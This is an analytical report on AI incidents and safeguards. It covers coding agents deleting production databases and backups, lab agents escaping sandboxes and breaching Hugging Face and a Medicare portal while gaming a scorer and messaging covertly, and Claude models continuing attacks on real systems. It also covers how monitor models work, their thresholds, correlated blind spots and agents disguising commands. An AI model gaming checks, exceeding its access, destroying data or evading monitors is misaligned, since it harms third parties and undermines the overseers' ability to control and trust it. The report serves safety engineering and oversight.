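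- Also from 25 August, a change to the code that picks each next token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system could then drop the most probable token.

None of these was a fault in what the models had learned. They belong with the infrastructure, configuration and code failures in Microsoft's table.

Anthropic was running benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints were increasing, but the three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, and engineers could not connect the complaints to a particular change.

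The routing error shows that an average can hide a problem that affects few requests. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If misrouting made a bad answer 10 percentage points more likely (an invented figure), the overall rate of bad answers would have risen by 0.08 points. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

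Offline evaluation could hardly have found this fault, because the model passes when it is tested on the right server. The IEEE Computer Society lists incorrect routing between model versions and misconfigured canary releases among the failures that rarely show up offline.

Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. It promised more sensitive evaluations and began running quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which needs only a few lines of ordinary code and uses decades-old techniques, but engineers had to expect the problem before they could write it. Detecting a slight loss of quality in free-form answers is much harder, and Anthropic needed better AI-specific measurements to do it.

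### Grok's prompt and code changes

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt and had circumvented the review that such changes were supposed to go through.

xAI could easily see the fault without a new way to measure it. Prompt changes required review, but an employee could skip it, so the requirement worked more like a written policy than an access control. xAI said it would prevent staff from changing the prompt without review, publish the prompts, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

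In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, not the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had given Grok instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not be afraid to offend, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. xAI suspended the bot's public replies, removed the code and restructured the system.

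Its public explanation described no trial on a small share of users. Even a short trial would probably have helped, because praise for Hitler is easy to notice. Testing the new instructions against a few dozen hostile posts might have been enough.

The July failure also came less than two months after xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring. The monitoring was either not fully in place or too slow, so a company's list of remedies is weak evidence that it has fixed the problem. The same caution applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. All three accounts come from the companies themselves, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a piece of code instead of its model.

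### Old controls and new measuring instruments

All four failures arguably support the case for routine controls. Engineers were staging releases, reviewing changes and keeping earlier versions long before language models, and stricter use of those practices might have prevented or shortened the harm in each case. The case is strongest for Grok, where a review that nobody could bypass and a basic trial would probably have been enough.

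The case for staged release is weaker for OpenAI, because a staged release compares measurements and OpenAI's measurements favoured the faulty version. The company needed a test for sycophancy to catch the fault without relying on testers' unease. One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same factual question many times, with the user hinting at a different answer each time, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer to agree. Another model usually has to grade free-form replies, and it can make mistakes.

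Researchers had already done much of this work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) used tests that found sycophancy in five AI assistants. Such tests were newer than staged release, but they were available about 18 months before OpenAI needed them. OpenAI had not made a sycophancy test part of its launch decision, which is a failure of ordinary engineering discipline as much as a lack of tools.

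A company often needs both staged release and behavioural tests to prevent an incident, unlike in the earlier examples, where either of two measures would have been enough. Suppose a release process stops 90% of the faults that its tests can detect, and the tests can detect half of all faults. The process then stops 45% of all faults. If new behavioural tests raise the detectable share to 80%, it stops 72%. But if the company releases every change to all its users at once and checks the results afterwards, the same tests prevent no incidents, although they may shorten them. The 72%, including the 27 points gained by adding the new tests, therefore depends on both measures and should not be credited to either alone.

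Another weakness of specific tests is that somebody has to think of the fault first. After April 2025 every large developer had reason to test for sycophancy, but the next unwelcome behaviour may be one that nobody has named. Human testers with no checklist are slow and unreliable, but they did notice that something was wrong with GPT-4o. A small trial can also catch faults that no evaluation covers, if users can complain easily and an engineer has the authority to act on their complaints.

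### Recalls of AI medical devices

Software companies choose which failures to describe, but US medical device makers must report recalls made to reduce a health risk, so the record for AI medical devices is more complete. Lee, Patel and colleagues analysed this record in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025).

By November 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 AI-enabled medical devices. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most recalls involved devices whose makers had not reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or patient data.

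Early recalls are consistent with too little testing before release. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. For many of these products, the first months of hospital use therefore partly serve as a canary release, but without a limit on the number of patients or a comparison group.

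The figures do not prove that validation prevents recalls. As with IBM's survey of breached organisations, we would need to know how many of the other 890 devices also lacked validation. Recalls also depend on how widely a device is used. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can find a fault. A device that few doctors use may be inaccurate and never be recalled. A fairer comparison would match validated and unvalidated devices of the same type and age, and count recalls per patient examined.

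## Redundancy, backups and independent safeguards

Testing never finds every fault, so engineers also add redundancy, which can serve three purposes. A second barrier stops an accident that the first safeguard let through, as emergency braking does when a driver isn't looking. A fallback keeps a service running, or brings it to a safe stop, when the normal system cannot handle a situation. A backup is a copy that the owner can use to undo damage. An organisation with excellent backups may have no second barrier, so a post-incident review that cites only "a lack of redundancy" doesn't identify which kind was missing.

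### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of those actions. But safeguards often fail for the same reason. For example, two alarms on one power supply both stop working when the power fails.

The simplest correction is a common-cause model called the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers developed for nuclear power in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If each safeguard misses a share q of cases, then

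joint miss rate = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 10% and β at 20%, the probability that the shared cause defeats both safeguards (the first term) is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The probability that both fail independently (the second term) is (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.64%. The total is about 2.6%, and the shared cause accounts for three quarters of it.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both miss | Three safeguards all miss |
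|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When β, the shared fraction, is 20%, adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers the miss rate only from 2.6% to 2.1%. Halving β to 10% lowers it to 1.8% with only two safeguards. β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare and designers tend not to notice a shared weakness until it causes a joint failure.

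### The second barrier in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and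 looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These were real problems, since a second safeguard that interferes with the first can make both less reliable. But Uber solved them after the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system takes priority.

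Volvo simulated what its braking would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, so these results are probably a best case.

Uber had also removed a human safeguard, the second operator. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that this reduced redundancy and made the remaining operator's task harder. A second person looking at a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian, but would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

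The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB attributes this to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A human supervisor is therefore not independent of the system, because the supervisor becomes less likely to catch the next mistake as the software makes fewer of them. Similarly, people who approve dozens of harmless commands stop reading them.

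Better AI might also have prevented the death. Uber reran the scenario with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The crash therefore counts as preventable by either a routine control or a better model. The Volvo braking system was already in the car on the night of the crash, but the improved software did not yet exist.

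### Waymo's fallback in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

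Remote help works well when cars need it at different times, but in a power cut many cars need it at once and for the same reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If all 829 had asked for help at the same moment, with all 70 operators free and each request taking one minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes.

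In the same period, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of them, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. KQED and the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, both reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many cars as were in the area.

Emergency services were still seriously affected. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The city's records cannot show how much of the day's wider disruption Waymo caused, because the power cut itself slowed traffic and increased emergency calls.

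The hotline was supposed to be a further fallback for cars that remote workers had failed to move. But according to the SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests that overloaded the remote workers had also delayed answers on the hotline.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra operators would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help, but a company would need a great many to cover an event that affects every car in a city.

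Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' need for help. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there would not need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, product director Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check, so safety at those junctions depends more on the car's software. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. The company said it had improved staffing for major incidents but would not give supervisors a number.

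The industry's standard classification of automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that this definition needs a minimum requirement, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he points to cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes as evidence. If a car could always clear the road before waiting for an answer, a delay would inconvenience its passengers but would not block an ambulance.

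Cars have since become stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). That November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither event shows whether the blackout fix works, but they suggest that planning for one shared cause of failure at a time leaves a fleet exposed to the next one.

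### Two deleted databases and their backups

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes the February 2026 deletion of the production database at DataTalks.Club, the site he runs. It began when he tried to save perhaps $5–10 a month by adding a new website to the cloud setup that already ran his course platform, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate. He managed the setup with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and records them in a "state file".

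Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old computer to compare against. The agent loaded the old state file, which listed the real systems, and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list. This deleted the database, along with two and a half years of students' work and every automatic snapshot he could see.

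PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with one request to the hosting company Railway. An article reposted on bubbles.town says the agent had found a token in an unrelated file. The token was created to manage web addresses but could also delete storage volumes. Railway kept each volume's backups in the volume itself.

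| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the backups lay | Automatic snapshots in the same cloud account | In the same storage volume as the database |
| Could the agent's access delete them? | Yes, all those visible to the owner | Yes, in the same request |
| What was recovered | The full database, by the owner's account | Apparently everything |
| Source of the recovery | A snapshot that only Amazon's staff could see | Railway's own recovery work |
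| Time to recovery | 24 hours | About three days |

Both companies had backups that would have helped if a disk had failed or a table had become corrupted. The backups did not protect against a command to delete everything, because the same access controlled the original and the copies. In the beta-factor model, β was close to 100% for this kind of failure.

Neither recovery depended on anything the customer had planned. Crane at first believed he had lost three months of reservations and customer sign-ups, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Grigorev had to buy a more expensive support plan to get a quick answer, and he had begun planning for permanent loss. A company that takes these two cases as evidence that deleted data can usually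 be recovered is relying on its provider's goodwill and on copies it cannot inspect.

Even a successful restoration may lose recent work. Grigorev's automatic backup ran at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m. If Amazon restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, the recovered data would not include anything students submitted in the 21 hours between.

Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage, turned on deletion protection, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This tests whether the backup can be restored, though a query that counts rows would not reveal that some of them were wrong.

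None of the changes he lists puts the backups in a separate account, so someone with full control of the existing account could probably still delete them all, though it would take more steps. Keeping a copy that the working credentials cannot delete is a long-established practice, and it would have covered both cases regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

Railway responded by widening its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. A mistaken deletion can be undone if somebody notices it within that time. The owner of a live database will usually notice at once, but a company may not miss an old archive for months.

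### Is a second model a second barrier?

Developers increasingly have one AI model check another's work, and AI laboratories use models to monitor their own agents. The beta-factor calculation shows why such checks help less when both models often fail on the same cases. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they are likely to share mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same errors, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared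 more errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is a concern for oversight because a company that replaces both its agent and its monitor with better models may make their mistakes less independent, even as each becomes more accurate.

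The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It is not β, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. The tests also used exam questions and job applications, whereas a monitor usually has to decide whether an action is dangerous. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong monitors always agree. A buyer needs to know the share of dangerous actions missed by the first safeguard that the second also misses.

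Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and planted dangerous commands measured how often a person and a classifier both miss the same command. The classifier let through 12.1% of the commands that people had approved and 4.2% of those they had refused. This suggests that commands that fooled people were also harder for the classifier, although the second percentage rests on just six misses. Overall, 10.4% of the commands passed both checks, compared with the 9.5% expected if the two had failed independently.

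That overlap was modest, but it may be larger between two strong models. Each might catch most dangerous actions, but the few that one misses could be the ones the other is most likely to miss. To find out, a company has to run both on the same dangerous cases and count how many both miss.

An attacker can deliberately make safeguards more likely to fail together. If an agent and its monitor read the same malicious email, a well-written instruction in it may mislead both. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the monitor only the user's request and the proposed action, but the monitor may then lack context it needs to judge the action. Using a different developer's model as the monitor should also help somewhat, though leading models' errors are correlated, which limits the benefit.

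When a fixed rule can describe an action, a conventional control is usually a more independent second barrier than another model. A database that rejects a delete command because the account lacks permission will do so even if the language model has misunderstood the request. But the agent's error can defeat this control too if the agent can change the permissions. Permissions often cannot catch misread requests, so a second model may be worth adding for those, even though its judgement is not fully independent of the first's. Because of that overlap, multiplying the two models' miss rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both will miss an error.

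### Harm that a copy cannot repair

Backups can restore lost data, but they cannot undo a disclosure. If the agent at DataTalks.Club had published the students' records instead of deleting them, restoring the database would not have helped. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but the recipient may have already moved the money. The death in Tempe and the 40-minute delay in the patient's ambulance could not be reversed at all.

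A delay can give people time to cancel some of these actions. An email system can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a bank can hold a large payment overnight. A delay doesn't suit an agent that people use for its speed. Once data has left the organisation or a car has hit someone, only a barrier that acted earlier could have helped.

Backups can increase the risk of disclosure, since each copy is another place data can leak from. A company that tests its backups by restoring its customer database every night may have to keep a working replica, which needs as much protection as the original.

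## Containment failures at AI laboratories and monitoring by models

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for tests and research broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are a harder test of routine controls than the deletion of a database, because both companies employ security specialists and were already using monitor models, and some of the agents could find software flaws that nobody had reported. The agents also ran without some of the safeguards that customers get, partly because a developer cannot measure how well a model attacks software if a filter blocks the attacks.

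### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. They could install software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network, and many shared a credential for it. This server was the weak point because it could reach the internet.

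In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the server. Over the next two months, OpenAI's staff or tools detected something wrong four times.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the server |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
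| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the known flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test within six hours |

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They also took more credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident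 and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to the company's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed signals, and the security advisory firm IANS goes further in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The dates support both accounts. A team saw agents exchanging messages in May and responders saw it again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this in early July. However, stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in, since OpenAI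 resumed testing after the far more alarming discovery of 5 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

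Many of these agents had an impossible task. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Removing the broken tasks would probably have eliminated much of the reason to cheat.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer. The agents could already produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If so, hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to prevent the attack.

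The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could redact non-public information, and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. According to The Decoder, METR wants future reviews to assess whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes. For this incident, the evidence on remedies comes mostly from OpenAI, apart from an offline rebuild of part of the attack.

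Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were behind it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts its security alerts, and connecting several of them revealed the compromise. Staff then used other AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's samples of attack code from an attacker's. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

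The intruders had entered through weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. Hugging Face fixed these weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials and restricted what could run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread over a weekend, so the old alert system was probably too slow.

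### An open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each of the six, Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the supplier of the test environment, had left the connection open.

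Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious incident, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it.

The missing safeguard was a check that the environment was sealed. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. It initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

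The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern, but warns that three incidents in different settings are not a controlled comparison.

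Anthropic's assessment became harsher within a month. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it still blames operational security, largely because it had relied on a single layer of defence. But it adds two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

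The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a sealed sandbox would have defeated the purpose of the test.

Google may have had a similar case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions that Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, which conflicts with Anthropic's April dates, so its account needs better confirmation.

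### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's agents also caused harm outside security tests. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around this.

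The portal was an old system with a flaw that let outsiders give it instructions without a password. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

Detecting and reporting the breach took far longer than the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing its agents' past activity. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 35 hours after that. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials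 learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the access, and that Albanese said investigators would look into why. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform.

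### The announced remedies

Most of the remedies fall clearly on one side of the line between routine controls and new tooling.

| Purpose | Routine controls | New tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents off outside networks | Approved destinations only, with separate controls at two layers (OpenAI); stronger sandboxes (Anthropic) | |
| Limit credentials | No shared credential for new work (OpenAI); keys kept outside the sandbox (Anthropic); replacement of stolen keys (Hugging Face) | |
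| Check suppliers and test environments | Verification of the network before every evaluation (Anthropic) | Supervised escape attempts by the model under test (Anthropic) |
| Detect trouble | More sensors on machines (OpenAI); faster alerts (Hugging Face) | Monitor models that read reasoning traces and actions (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Respond and notify | Named decision-makers and rules for escalation (OpenAI); review of incident handling (Australia) | A classifier that ends a task without waiting for a person (Anthropic) |
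| Change the model's behaviour | Written limits on scope and solvable tasks (Anthropic) | Alignment training (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Decide whether a training run may start | | Safety cases for training |

Some of this work was unfinished when the companies announced it. OpenAI, for instance, was still developing tools that would let staff halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear and railway operators have long used safety cases, but this report counts them as new tooling because a safety case for AI training has to address questions those industries never faced, such as whether a training run will teach a model to cheat.

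A safety case can also govern a test. For ExploitGym, its central claim would have been that agents could not reach the internet. Responders' findings on 5 July undermined that claim, and a binding safety case would have required new evidence before the restart on 7 July. This requirement only helps if the person reviewing the evidence can refuse to approve the restart.

Alignment training has some experimental support. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems increased during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded successful cheating. Anthropic tested a similar explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations partly based on the 2026 incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Before that training, the model did not misbehave as much, which suggests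 the training was a cause. But another language model simulated all the tools, and the training was more concentrated than any developer would intend.

### How a monitor model works

A monitor model's input can include the user's request, the task's limits, and the agent's commands and their results. It can also include the agent's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text the agent writes while working out what to do.

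The monitor typically produces a score, sometimes with a category such as data theft and a short explanation. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a response. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's target is for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

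The threshold involves the same trade-off as in an injection detector. The share of flags that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that really are dangerous, r is the share of dangerous runs that the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake.

Anthropic's review found six runs in 141,006, which gives a realistic value for p of about 1 in 23,500. The true value may be higher if the review missed any. The table applies three hypothetical monitor settings to 141,006 runs.

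| Threshold | Dangerous runs flagged (r) | Harmless runs flagged (f) | Expected catches out of 6 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 5.9 | 7,050 | 0.08% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.5% | 5.4 | 705 | 0.8% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 3.6 | 14 | 20% |

At the medium setting, reviewers would check about 130 false alarms for every real incident. Checking every flag would take nearly 180 hours at 15 minutes each. The high setting would need less than five hours of review but would probably miss two or three of the six incidents. A developer can reduce this trade-off by having a second model check more thoroughly whatever the first one flags. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes, as models often do.

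The same monitor's flags would be correct much more often in an event like the one at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If 1,200 out of 30,000 were misbehaving, 88% of the flags at the medium setting would be correct. Even a monitor that flagged only 1% of the misbehaving agents would be expected to flag about 12 of them. Large coordinated incidents are therefore much easier for a monitor to detect than a few stray runs.

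### Monitors in use

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because so many agents were involved. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" model, which checks certain commands in its coding product before they take effect, on a set of recorded runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These tests were retrospective, and OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. It also has an interest in the results because it has to restore confidence in its own safeguards.

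Alerts also help only if people act on them. OpenAI's ordinary security tool raised a correct alert on 27 June, but the staff who investigated it let the test continue. At Anthropic, monitors look for flawed training tasks, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. People who see mostly false alarms tend to dismiss correct ones too. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

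The clearest successes in real use are Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion and the searches of old records that uncovered the Anthropic and Medicare incidents. Those searches came weeks or months too late to prevent anything. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work. Both companies had monitor models but were not applying them fully where the incidents happened. None of these accounts includes a live monitor's miss and false-alarm rates, which a buyer would need to fill in the table above.

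A monitor is also only as reliable as the record it reads. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. Both findings could be true if the monitors use a separate record. Either way, a developer should collect the monitor's record outside the agent's reach, as security teams have long done with logs.

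Reasoning traces have been unusually informative so far, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. This could change if training penalises a model for what it writes in its traces, since the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and it has since added technical barriers. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning shows overseers less about what it is doing.

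### Ordinary faults and capable agents

Much of the evidence suggests that isolation failed for ordinary reasons. OpenAI let many agents share a credential and a server that could reach the internet, and did not act on a correct alert. Anthropic had not verified its supplier's network. The Medicare portal was out of date. A competent security auditor could have listed most of these faults in advance, and fixing them requires no understanding of language models.

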